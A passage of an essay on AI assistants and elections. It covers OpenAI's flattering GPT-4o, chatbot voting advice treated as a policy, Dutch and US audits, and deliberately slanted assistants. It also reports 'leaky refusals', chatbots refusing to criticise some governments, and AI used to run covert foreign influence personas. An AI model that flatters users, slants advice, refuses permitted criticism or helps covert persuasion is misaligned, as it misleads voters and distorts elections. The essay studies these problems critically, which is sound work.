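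Keeping the March version is harder to defend. On the reporters' account, OpenAI accepted some flattery as a side effect of better maths and coding. That can be justified if the benefits are large enough and the firm is working on a less flattering model that keeps them. Keeping a flattering model in order to bring people back would be much worse. The flattery would then be a means of making money, and the firm would be welcoming the result in the way that Christiano's definition requires. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says that it tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

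Internal records might show which description is right. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026. Eight states sued the company in October. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, the eight states argue that an agreeable chatbot wins people's confidence, which gives its bad advice more influence over vulnerable people. No court has ruled on these claims.

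Restoring GPT-4o in August raises a further problem, because subscribers had asked for it. Some were grateful to it, including Brandon Estrella, who told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. Their consent counts for something, but a preference the product helped form is weaker evidence that keeping it is good for people.

Blaming firms only for what they know would also reward them for not looking. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process in April 2025, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Firms should therefore also have a duty to look for harms they could reasonably expect. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was talking about chatbots that keep people coming back, and a firm could more plausibly say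 it had not foreseen an effect on public debate.

A firm may know what its chatbot is doing to people and still not wrong the public. If it learns that the chatbot feeds one man's delusions and carries on, it wrongs him. But if the chatbot has made millions of people slightly more stubborn, each of them has only a slight complaint, and the public as a whole has a complaint only if it was entitled to something better. That entitlement is easiest to defend for the city's own chatbot. Suppose officials read the logs a month before the referendum, see what the chatbot has been telling parents, and leave it running until polling day. They would wrong even the residents who never used it, because a city government owes all its voters an honest vote.

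## An AI assistant's default behaviour as a policy for millions of conversations

City officials who read a single conversation with their water chatbot would see little wrong with it, only a worried parent getting a slightly too agreeable answer. They would see the problem only by reading all the logs, because the chatbot gave most worried parents much the same answer, and together those answers changed the vote.

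*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its assistant Claude, describes how the company intends Claude to behave. It calls Claude's decisions about how to reply "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different needs send similar messages. It suggests imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message and asking which reply would be best overall. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most senders are curious or careful, so Claude should answer. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would do harm.

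The same exercise works for a question about voting. Hardly anyone will misuse the answer, but the answers together may have a large influence on an election. So we should judge the assistant's default behaviour, which is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has given relevant instructions.

For a human adviser, asking what would happen if everyone gave the same advice is a thought experiment, but for an AI developer it is closer to a forecast, because copies of one model will answer all its users. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its replies vary and its policy is a set of probabilities. A model that names one party in 60 percent of its replies and another in 40 percent has a policy, even though nobody can predict its next reply.

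### One adviser with millions of clients

Suppose a million voters ask friends and relatives how to vote. Each of 100,000 advisers speaks to ten voters and misleads one of them, to the left or to the right with equal probability. Together they mislead 100,000 people, but the mistakes nearly cancel, typically leaving one side with a surplus of about 300 votes. If an AI assistant advises the same million people and misleads one in ten, always to the left, it also misleads 100,000 people, but all of those votes go to the left.

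The same number of people have a personal complaint in both cases. If the wrong is only to individuals, the assistant has done no worse than the friends, although only the assistant could have decided the election. The contrast is less sharp in reality, because real friends read the same newspapers and make some of the same mistakes.

Scale also makes rare users certain to appear. If one person in 10,000 would be badly hurt by a certain answer, an adviser with 50 clients has about a 0.5 percent chance of having such a client. An assistant with 10 million users has about a thousand such users, so its developer can't call the harm bad luck, as the adviser could. In elections, these may be people who act on a wrong date. When researchers asked Claude how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, it gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, according to NPR's *AI chatbots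 are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Most people who ask that question are probably registered already, but a few would wait for the false deadline and lose their vote.

The last change is that one firm's choice replaces the separate judgments of many advisers. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have studied this in software that screens job applicants and borrowers. They argue that an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the people she turns away, because she doesn't owe it to them to pursue her own interests efficiently. But if most employers use the same software and it has learned an equally silly rule, the applicants it rejects can hardly find work anywhere. Excluding people from so many opportunities needs a justification even when the rule is sensible, and a silly rule has none.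 Creel and Hellman therefore locate the wrong in the uniformity of the decisions, not their arbitrariness. They add that competing programs trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so breaking up a monopoly may not be enough.

In an election, the party is more like the rejected applicant than the voter is. A party that one newspaper doesn't cover can seek coverage elsewhere, but a party that every popular assistant leaves out loses a way to reach all their users. The voter can still choose any party on the ballot, but she loses a useful second opinion, since another assistant may agree with hers only because both learned from the same material.

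Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness. Where several programs do about equally well but make different mistakes, an employer could pick one at random for each decision, so that no good applicant is rejected every time. An AI assistant giving voting advice could do something similar. Several parties often fit a user about equally well, and the assistant could then vary which one it names first without leaving her worse off. Random advice would make no sense if one party clearly fitted her best.

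### The person who asked

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and asked it to research the races on that basis. An objector can say that this was a conversation between one man and the tool he chose. A good doctor doesn't give a patient second-best treatment because of what a million other patients might ask for, and it's hard to see why Johnson should get worse advice because of what strangers might ask ChatGPT.

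Much of this is compatible with judging replies as policies. Anthropic's exercise covers everyone who might plausibly send a given message in its context, and hardly anyone but Johnson would send his. As a user says more about himself, the group shrinks, until the best policy for the group is good advice for him. The policy view matters most for short, common questions from people the assistant knows nothing about.

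Even Johnson's conversation contained habits that other users would encounter. ChatGPT described Senator Shelley Moore Capito's immigration record in some detail. It told him that her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had published less on the subject, and that it had not guessed her views from her party. This care is commendable in one conversation, but across every race in the country the same habit would give fuller descriptions to candidates with longer records, who are often the incumbents.

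Advice can also be good for every user and still tilt an election. Suppose 100,000 users hold views that fit two parties equally well, and the assistant always names the same one. Each user gets a party that suits her, so none has reason to complain. But one party receives all 100,000 recommendations, and, as with Zittrain's selective voting reminder, no user could see this from her own screen. The objector is right that these users got what they asked for, but it doesn't follow that the developer has treated the parties or the other voters fairly.

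The objection does limit what a developer may do about such effects. If a developer noticed its assistant sending too many people to one party, and corrected the total by having it tell some of that party's natural supporters that the other party suits them better, the overall result might be fairer, but the developer would be manipulating those users. A developer may consider the public when choosing among honest replies, but that concern can't justify a dishonest one.

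### "Who should I vote for?" under four defaults

Suppose a country has 10 million voters and two parties, the Reds and the Blues. A million voters ask the same assistant which party to vote for. Young people use it most and lean Red, so 600,000 of those who ask would vote Red if they thought it over, and 400,000 would vote Blue. Assume that any slant in the assistant favours the Blues. The developer can choose among four defaults.

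- The assistant refuses. Suppose 2 percent of those who asked then don't vote at all, because they have nowhere else they would look.
- The assistant describes both parties. Suppose only 1 percent stay at home. One description in 20 contains a mistake that flatters the Blues, and one in 20 of the Red-leaning people who read such a mistake switches.
- The assistant asks about the user's views and names the closer party. Nobody stays at home, and 30 percent do as it suggests. It wrongly matches one Red-leaning user in ten to the Blues.
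- The assistant recommends the Blues to everyone without asking anything. Nobody stays at home, and 10 percent do as it suggests.

| Default | Stay at home | Vote against their own considered view | Gain in the Blues' margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 20,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Describe | 10,000 | about 1,500 | about 5,000 |
| Match | 0 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| Recommend | 0 | 60,000 | 120,000 |

Each voter who switches from one party to the other changes the margin by two votes. Refusing also helps the Blues, even though the assistant has said nothing about either party, because the people who rely on it are disproportionately Red.

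Recommending is the worst policy for both voters and the result. The ranking of the other three depends on which of these the developer cares about more. Refusing changes the margin least but leaves 20,000 people not voting, whereas describing the parties leaves 11,500 people either not voting or voting against their own view. Matching is better than refusing for voters but changes the margin much more. If matching were wrong for only one Red-leaning user in fifty, however, 3,600 people would vote against their own view and the margin would move by 7,200. Matching would then be the best of the four policies for voters, and its effect on the result would be close to that of describing.

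Mistakes in both directions would mislead more people but change the result less. If the matching were wrong for one user in ten in each camp, 30,000 people instead of 18,000 would vote against their own view, but the Blues' margin would grow by only 12,000.

All these rates are assumptions, and the guess about how many people a refusal keeps at home matters most. If it were half a percent, refusing would mean 5,000 fewer votes and might well be the best choice. But refusing would be neutral only if it kept nobody at home, or if the people it kept at home were evenly divided between the parties. Anthropic makes the same point more generally in its document, where it tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe.

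Refusals that might each look like ordinary caution can also, taken together, protect the rulers who least tolerate criticism. Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions for Meta. The study found that major AI systems are more likely to refuse requests to criticise restrictive governments. Claude, for example, agreed to write a pamphlet criticising Trump or Britain's King Charles, but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

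Developers set different limits on what their models will answer. The Future of Free Speech, an organisation that studies censorship, gave eight models more than 500 prompts on contested topics and found that xAI's Grok 4 answered the most and the Chinese models Qwen3 and DeepSeek the fewest. It also found that refusals had become less common since 2024. The variety among models protects users from any one firm's caution. Brazil gave up that protection for voting advice in March 2026, when its electoral court banned chatbots from giving it.

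### What chatbots tell voters

A tenth of the electorate is a high but plausible assumption for how many people ask an AI assistant for voting advice. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that one Dutch citizen in ten planned to use such advice in the parliamentary election of October 2025. Before the British local elections of May 2026, nearly 5 percent of voters had already used it, and one in seven were open to doing so. A Dutch survey in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) found that 17.2 percent of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to ask an AI, compared with 5.9 percent of those aged 55 and over. An assistant's errors would therefore affect younger voters more. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that only a small share of American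 voters knowingly turn to chatbots for election information. Others may get it from AI without realising, because search engines now put AI answers above their results.

In *AP warns* (2025), published a week before the October election, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) compared four well-known chatbots with two established online voting tools, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. In over 56 percent of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, whatever the user had asked. For one chatbot the figure was over 80 percent. Fifteen parties were in the running, and Security Management's *AP waarschuwt* lists several that the chatbots almost never put first, including the Christian Democrats.

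The two favoured parties went on to win just under 30 percent of the vote between them. The authority's test cases may not have matched the electorate, so the gap between 30 and 56 percent doesn't measure the error exactly, but it is very large. The mistakes favoured one party on the right and one on the left, so the chatbots may have been nearly balanced on a left-right scale. But the mistakes left no middle ground, as Erikson points out, and every centrist party lost recommendations.

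In this case several firms' chatbots shared a fault, as Creel and Hellman predict. A voter who consulted a second chatbot would often have been given the same two parties. There is no sign in the election result that this decided the outcome, since the centrist party D66, which the chatbots also seldom put first, finished narrowly ahead of the PVV. Most voters hadn't asked a chatbot, and many who had may have ignored the answer.

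The authority repeated the exercise for the municipal elections of March 2026. The chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, apparently because they had less information about them. Local parties together win roughly a third of the vote in Dutch municipal elections, so this error affects a large part of the ballot. It can occur without any prejudice against local parties, because an assistant that recommends only parties it has information about will favour those that have written the most.

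NPR's November report describes political groups writing material so that chatbots will find and repeat it. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may just reflect who worked hardest to get into it. If so, outsiders with their own aims may partly shape what looks like one firm's policy.

### The American midterms

Two weeks before the midterms, Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) reported that popular chatbots won't say whom to vote for. NPR reporters then posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and put identical prompts to five chatbots. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI gave them names that matched their stated politics. Google's Gemini never did.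 Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit organisation that studies chatbots and elections, calls such replies "leaky refusals".

A default policy covers what the assistant does after the second and third message as well as the first, so an assistant that refuses once and then complies has a policy of advising people who persist. This policy helps confident users more than hesitant ones. Ahmed thinks chatbots should explain where candidates stand and never recommend one. The chatbots' lists of candidates are easier to defend than he allows, because the supposed liberal asked which candidates were furthest to the left on abortion, and that question has a factual answer. In terms of the four defaults, the chatbots matched users to candidates and didn't push candidates of their own.

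Accuracy was a bigger problem. Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbot products on real voters' questions in October. It found that 13.9 percent of the answers on how and when to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date on one in three of these questions, Microsoft Copilot's on one in four, and ChatGPT's on one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the testing went through its programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that a separate comparison with the ordinary website gave similar results.

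These errors varied more between products than between questions, whereas the Dutch chatbots shared a preference for two parties. A voter who checks a polling date with a second chatbot therefore has a fair chance of catching a mistake. David Rand, who worked on several of the persuasion experiments, gives Marketplace's listeners much the same advice. Comparing two chatbots' choices of party is less likely to help. Rafael Batista, who studies the subject at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that he hadn't seen evidence that cross-checking works.

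Error rates also depend heavily on what researchers ask and what they count. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a testing company, found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of chatbots' answers about elections in May. Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent of answers across all its questions. The table above uses a figure close to the lower rate.

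### Slanted assistants and writing aids

Most of these errors were presumably accidents, but experimenters have also built assistants with a deliberate slant to see whether it influences people who are using them for something else. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Americans use a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none while they formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divided an imaginary city budget. Participants moved towards their chatbot's slant, even when it conflicted with their own party. Those who knew more about AI seemed to move a little less.

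The objection that the user asked is harder to apply to writing aids. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. The suggestions changed what those people wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended the method to issues such as the death penalty and fracking, in two experiments with 2,582 participants. Attitudes again moved towards the suggestions, and most participants didn't notice the bias.

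The people in these experiments wanted help with a sentence and hadn't asked the assistant what to think. If a popular email program had a similar slant, its developer couldn't say that users had invited its opinion. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that warning people about the bias, before or after, did not reduce the shift, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning halved the effect of an openly persuasive chatbot. This may be because people can resist a chatbot's arguments when they are arguing with it, but have made the argument themselves once they accept its suggestion.

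These experiments were short, and the researchers chose strong slants. Kalla's eight-week test of a covertly persuasive chatbot found much smaller effects. Any slants in commercial assistants are probably milder, but far more people use those assistants. In an essay on French voters, *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, Badouard (2026) recalls that sociologists since the 1950s have found the media's direct influence to be weak, because people follow their own social group and its better-informed members who discuss the news. This suggests that chatbots are unlikely to dictate votes. But the separate judgments of those better-informed members are part of what limits the media's influence, so that limit could weaken if they all began to consult the same assistant.

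### The published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that bear on political influence at scale. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the company won't allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Elsewhere, OpenAI describes a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should not steer users to serve an agenda and should be objective by default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, also lists a rule against helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views".

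The same version also told models not to avoid a subject if doing so across many conversations could push some opinions out of public debate, as quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints*. OpenAI revised the rules on 18 August 2026, and the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't concern politics.

Anthropic's document states the reason more explicitly. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society compared with a single individual". By default, Claude should show "professional reticence" about its personal opinions on contested subjects such as abortion, though it may discuss the arguments. It should also offer balanced perspectives, unless a business turns this default off for a purpose such as debate practice. The document warns against making people's views more alike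 and making people too dependent on AI.

These rules are better suited to preventing an assistant from campaigning than to preventing results like the Dutch ones. A chatbot with no agenda and no opinions can still direct most users to two parties, and neither OpenAI's ban on steering with an agenda nor Anthropic's reticence about opinions would cover this. Anthropic's concern about views becoming alike is more relevant, but it sets no limit that a tester could apply. The rules also leave open whether an assistant should match users to parties. ChatGPT told Johnson that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates "according to criteria you choose". That is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's principles and, in practice, a form of matching.

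Other companies have published less. NPR found that Google also had an election policy, but that Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes Grok, had none, and that Meta's policy didn't mention its chatbot.

### Checking whether developers follow their rules

A policy is a set of probabilities, so one transcript can't show whether a company is following its own. A tester has to ask the assistant the same question many times, and smaller biases take more answers to detect. Each model in ISD's midterm audit answered 400 prompts. That many answers can estimate a percentage to within about 5 points, which is enough to catch a preference as large as the Dutch chatbots' for two parties. Detecting a tilt of one point takes about 10,000 answers, which would cost a large developer very little. In the example above, where 300,000 people act on the assistant's matching, a one-point error in the same direction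 would send 3,000 votes to the wrong party, and an audit of 400 answers would very probably miss it.

The prompts matter as much as their number. A test of voting advice needs users with stated views and some independent judgment of which party suits them. The Dutch authority got these from Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Those tools reflect choices about which issues count, so a developer could reasonably dispute a small discrepancy, though hardly one as large as the authority found. The test should go on for several messages, since the refusals in NPR's test stopped at the second or third. It should use the product that voters use, to avoid a dispute like the one about Claude's safeguards. Testers should also repeat it, because a company can change its assistant overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social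 Issues*, built a system that tracks over time which of more than 400 social issues models refuse to discuss. A similar system could track which parties they recommend.

A company's own tests carry less weight, partly because the company chooses what to measure. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* criticises OpenAI's research on political bias for never defining bias. The article says the research looks at whether ChatGPT acts as if it had opinions, amplifies users' emotional language or covers a topic one-sidedly. An assistant could pass these tests and still recommend the wrong party.

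Outsiders can't see what people really ask AI assistants. Erikson proposes independent audits with access to company data, which would let auditors check the answers voters received as well as those testers provoked. Auditors could then publish the direction of the errors as well as their number, since readers can't tell from an average error rate of 5 percent whom the mistakes favour.

To find out which default serves voters best, researchers would have to randomly assign consenting voters to an assistant that refuses, one that describes the parties or one that matches voters to parties, then check who voted and how well each person's vote fitted their views. Even a complete audit of replies wouldn't show this. The trial could also measure the share of people who stay at home after a refusal, which is currently guessed to be 2 percent.

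## Foreign influence operations and collective self-determination

Some domestic political groups write material for chatbots to repeat. When a foreign government does the same, or pays people to pose as voters, many people see a wrong that a domestic campaign using the same methods would not commit, because the election is none of the foreign government's business.

Suppose the river in the water referendum flows into a neighbouring country, whose government favours the sale because the private buyer has promised to take less water. That government's intelligence service, instead of the firm, sends the 200,000 false messages under the names of recipients' neighbours. Each recipient has the same complaint that she had against the firm. But the residents can also object that the decision was theirs to make together, and that a government with no part in it interfered by pretending to be some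 of them. This objection has the same form as Stilz's complaint about the dean, and it doesn't depend on whether the sale is a good idea.

The argument needs a way to distinguish taking part in a decision from merely influencing it. A foreign economist whose book on privatisation changes a thousand votes in a referendum has influenced the decision, but hardly anyone would say she had taken over part of it.

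### Why the ban on intervention misses manipulation

According to American intelligence agencies, Russia hacked the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 presidential election, passed the emails to WikiLeaks, and spread false stories on social media. Jens David Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell, takes this account as given in *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?* (2017) and looks for the rule of international law that Russia broke.

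Most international lawyers think spying breaks only domestic law. A treaty right to privacy might protect the people whose emails Russia took, but the United States has long held that most of that treaty doesn't bind a state outside its own territory.

International law also forbids states to intervene in one another's choice of political system. In its 1986 judgment on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice made coercion part of the test for unlawful intervention. Ohlin takes coercion to mean telling a state to do something or suffer a consequence, so that it gives in. He considers whether Russia made such a threat during the 2016 US election, perhaps by telling voters it would be less cooperative under Hillary Clinton, or by pressing Clinton to soften her policy. He finds no clear sign that Russia did either, and concludes that the hacking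 corroded democracy but may not have coerced anyone.

A rule against intervention that is built around coercion will miss influence that leaves people's options unchanged, as manipulation usually does. The Tallinn Manual, an influential guide by independent experts to the law of cyber operations, accordingly doesn't count propaganda by itself as intervention.

States also may not usurp one another's governmental functions, even without coercion. Altering the vote count would break this rule, because counting votes is a job for officials. But Russia published information and, as far as anyone knew, did not alter the count, and deciding how to vote isn't a governmental function.

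Ohlin thinks these rules fit badly because they protect the state, while the victim in 2016 was the American people. He therefore turns to self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political future. He argues that Russia violated this right by substituting its own government's will for that of American voters.

An election is supposed to reveal what the voters want, so a claim that interference distorted one needs a baseline, some account of what the election would have revealed without it. Ohlin answers that the election would have gone quite differently without the interference. If he means that Clinton would have won, nobody can verify that. Slupska, in *Election Hacking and the Global Politics of Attention*, objects that an open endorsement by Vladimir Putin, which Ohlin agrees is legal, would also have changed how the election went.

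Slupska suggests asking instead whether the interference systematically damaged the electorate's ability to concentrate on its choice. An endorsement gives voters something more to consider, whereas a series of leaks can crowd out every other subject. She assigns the right to the electorate rather than the state because Russia and China already use "internet sovereignty" to justify controlling what their citizens read. Her test explains what is wrong with the leaks better than what is wrong with the lies, since a quiet, false message about poisoned tap water takes up little of a city's attention.

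Ohlin also has to answer a charge of hypocrisy. Slupska cites a count of 117 elections in which the United States or the Soviet Union, later Russia, intervened between 1946 and 2000. Ohlin replies that a country that has broken a norm can still be a victim when someone else breaks it. He adds that interfering with a dictatorship differs from interfering with a genuine democracy, because only the second frustrates a people's self-government. (His sentence reverses the two, but the rest of the paragraph makes his meaning clear.) Slupska warns that this distinction could easily become an excuse for Western meddling.

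### A treaty right to form opinions

Customary international law depends on what states do and accept as law, and states disagree about election interference. In 1989 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 23 to condemn attempts to sway foreign elections, and later versions of the resolution won less support. On election interference, most governments that have published their views on cyberspace mention only acts such as altering the vote count.

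Philipp Rothkirch relies on treaties in *Foreign Election Interference* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022). The UN covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights both begin by declaring that "all peoples" have a right of self-determination.

Critics object that the right to self-determination protects only subject peoples, such as those in colonies. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada denied that Quebec could secede under international law, since it was neither a colony nor under foreign domination. Michael Schmitt, a co-editor of the Tallinn Manual, holds that the right isn't meant for cases where the people in question are all the citizens of a state.

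Rothkirch replies that "all peoples" contains no exception for peoples who already have states, and that the drafters meant to include them. The Canadian court was also deciding when a people may leave a state, not whether a people with a state keeps the right. Ohlin found that the rules on sovereignty, which could be said to take over at independence, leave a gap. *The Promise of Self-Determination* (Ohlin, 2020) discusses this objection and three others, including that the right might not bind a state acting outside its own territory. Rothkirch answers that the covenants limit many duties to people within a state's jurisdiction but do not limit the duty to respect self-determination in this way.

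He then interprets a people's right to decide "freely" in light of the right to vote, which the UN Human Rights Committee takes to require that voters form opinions without "manipulative interference of any kind". On this reading, foreign disinformation during an election violates the people's right to decide freely, even if every vote is counted correctly.

On this reading, a state breaches a collective right by manipulating individual voters, much as in Raz's account of joint rights. The Committee's standard doesn't mention nationality, so a domestic campaign that lied would also fall short of it. Foreign origin matters because the drafters understood self-determination as freedom from interference by other nations.

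Abhijeet Shrivastava's reply, *Tackling Foreign Election Interference Through Self-Determination* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2023), argues that lawyers could interpret customary law in the same way once they accept that a customary right exists. The right would then also bind states outside the covenants. His main criticism is that Rothkirch assumes disinformation is manipulative enough to violate the right. Without a threshold, one misleading Facebook post by a foreign official could be a violation. But a threshold of proven effect on voters would be hard to meet, because researchers still disagree about the effect of Russia's 2016 campaign. Shrivastava favours a threshold based on the kind of operation, under which states would agree to condemn large, coordinated campaigns that pose as domestic, without having to measure what each one achieved.

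He also notes that much of the debate leaves out countries with long experience of interference. Studies have found Russian disinformation in almost two dozen African countries. In the 1980s, postcolonial states pushed through General Assembly resolutions linking foreign propaganda to self-determination, despite opposition from Western governments.

### One referendum, four senders

Foreignness, secrecy and manipulation usually occur together in these cases, so it is hard to tell which of them is wrong. We can separate them by changing who sends what in the water referendum.

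| What voters receive | Foreign sender? | Hidden sender? | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper article by the neighbouring country's water minister, urging a yes vote | Yes | No | No |
| Genuine emails showing that the water company's managers hid a loss, posted anonymously by that country's intelligence service | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| False messages from the same service, under neighbours' names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
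| The same false messages, sent by a group of residents | No | Yes | Yes |

The minister's article wrongs nobody, because voters can see who wrote it and what his country stands to gain, and they can answer him. Barack Obama did much the same when he told British voters that Britain would be at the back of the queue for an American trade deal if it left the European Union. Influence is therefore not wrong just because it is foreign, although an open message can still be objectionable if it is a threat.

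The emails are harder to judge. Suppose an employee handed them over willingly, with no hacking involved. Residents who read them learn something true and relevant. But if they knew a foreign government had selected the emails, they would wonder what it had left out, as Americans might have done in 2016, when Russia leaked Democrats' emails but did not do the same to the Republicans. Hiding the source removes this reason for caution, which is similar to Christiano's point about persuaders who conceal a conflict of interest. Still, the residents may end up better informed, and a domestic leaker with a hidden motive would deserve much the same criticism.

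Comparing the last two cases shows what a lie's foreign origin adds to the wrong. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Rights and Wrongs of Electoral Interference* that it adds nothing, because hacking and deceiving voters are wrong whoever does them. He also thinks American politicians' lies affect American elections far more than Russian lies do. James Joyner replies in Outside the Beltway's *Foreign Interference in Elections* that a foreign power that does these things also violates national sovereignty, which he considers morally no different from an armed invasion. As Somin points out, that comparison is hard to accept for a campaign of false messages.

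Somin is right about each recipient, since a lie about her children's health does the same thing to her no matter who sent it. But the sender matters to the city as a whole, because the residents who lied were entitled to a say in the decision and took more than their share, while the foreign service took part without being entitled to any say.

Bengtson and Timmer (2026), in *Politics and Foreign Donations*, examine almost the same contrast and doubt that it matters. In 2021 the Dutch entrepreneur Steven Schuurman gave €1.25 million to Germany's Green Party and €1.35 million to two Dutch parties, citing climate change both times. One could say that he had too much influence at home and should have had none in Germany, or equally that he had too much in both countries. Foreign donors may be harder to hold to account and may know less about the country, but Bengtson and Timmer consider these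 differences of degree. They conclude that if large foreign donations are wrong, large domestic ones are wrong for the same reasons, and that the law should treat them alike.

Their argument is convincing for donors like Schuurman, but they set aside influence by states, and two of their replies don't apply to the intelligence service. Germans knew who Schuurman was and could punish the party that took his money. Residents can sue or prosecute neighbours who lie, but they can't prosecute an intelligence service they can't identify, or vote out the government behind it. And self-determination developed as a protection against rule by other states, which, unlike donors, can back their preferences with armies and foreign policy. A covert lie by a foreign state therefore seems worse than the same lie by residents, though mostly for reasons that wouldn't condemn the minister's article.

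### The case for some interference

Somin imagines a country about to vote on introducing slavery, where a neighbouring government pays for a persuasive campaign that defeats the proposal. Few people would object to that campaign. He thinks the United States was also right to help keep Communist parties out of power in France and Italy after the war, and that if a lie were the only way to stop slavery, telling it would be the lesser evil. In his view, democracies mostly stay out of one another's elections for prudential reasons, since they will have to deal with whoever wins.

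Fabre (2018) argues in *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* that some voters have no grounds to complain about foreign interference in their elections. She imagines a President Jones who has invaded a neighbouring country and will continue if he is re-elected, while his rival, Smith, would negotiate. Fabre holds that nobody has a right to authorise mass violations of human rights, including those of foreigners. In her view, people who vote for Jones anyway forfeit their claim to a free and fair election, so the invaded country doesn't wrong them by spreading propaganda, funding Smith or even tampering with the vote. Her real-world example is the 2000 Yugoslav election, in which many people believe American help enabled the opposition to defeat Slobodan Milošević.

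Some people vote for a warmonger because he has lied to them. Fabre mentions the Americans who in 1964 believed Lyndon Johnson's promise to seek no wider war in Vietnam. She replies that such a voter either would change her vote if she knew the truth, and so should welcome the interference, or would vote the same way, and so forfeits her right against it. But a voter who would change her vote may still object, like Stilz in her department, to an outsider choosing for her, even if he chooses what she would have wanted.

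Other people might support Jones only for his welfare reforms. Fabre accepts that subversion may infringe their rights, but compares it to a just war, which also harms innocent people. If the right to an undisturbed election belongs to the people jointly, her argument depends much more on this comparison, because Jones's supporters can't forfeit a shared right on behalf of Smith's supporters. Her argument then shows that a people's complaint can be outweighed, but not that they have no complaint.

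Fabre's defence is also provisional. She warns that disinformation and tampering might destroy trust in democracy, which could be worse than economic sanctions or even a very quick war. The defence covers only grave violations of human rights, so it does not excuse the neighbouring government's lies about the sale of a water company.

That government can instead say the sale affects its own people. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a law affects should have a vote on it. Bengtson and Timmer use it to argue that Schuurman had a stake in Germany's election, and they quote Sarah Song's example of American trade decisions that matter more to many Latin Americans than to many Americans. But even if Stilz is wrong to reject the principle, it gives the farmers downstream only a claim to votes, which officials would count openly with everyone else's. It doesn't entitle their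 government to an unknown amount of influence under false names. If the city won't give the farmers a vote, the minister can still make their case in his own name.

### How foreign operations use AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users it caught included state propaganda institutions. Some operators use AI to run networks of accounts. The Hacker News (2025) describes an earlier case in which a for-hire service used Claude to manage 100 personas on Facebook and X. The personas promoted fairly moderate views over a long period and interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators, likely based in China, who used ChatGPT to write code to automate logins on several platforms and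 to invent personas who lived in the United States.

Influence operations also use AI to translate text and hide the signs of translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Its promoters wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked for comments in English, and told it to remove any clue that they were Russian. The articles on the institute's website didn't come from OpenAI's models, and some clues remained there. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies. The Council on Foreign Relations says the site listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

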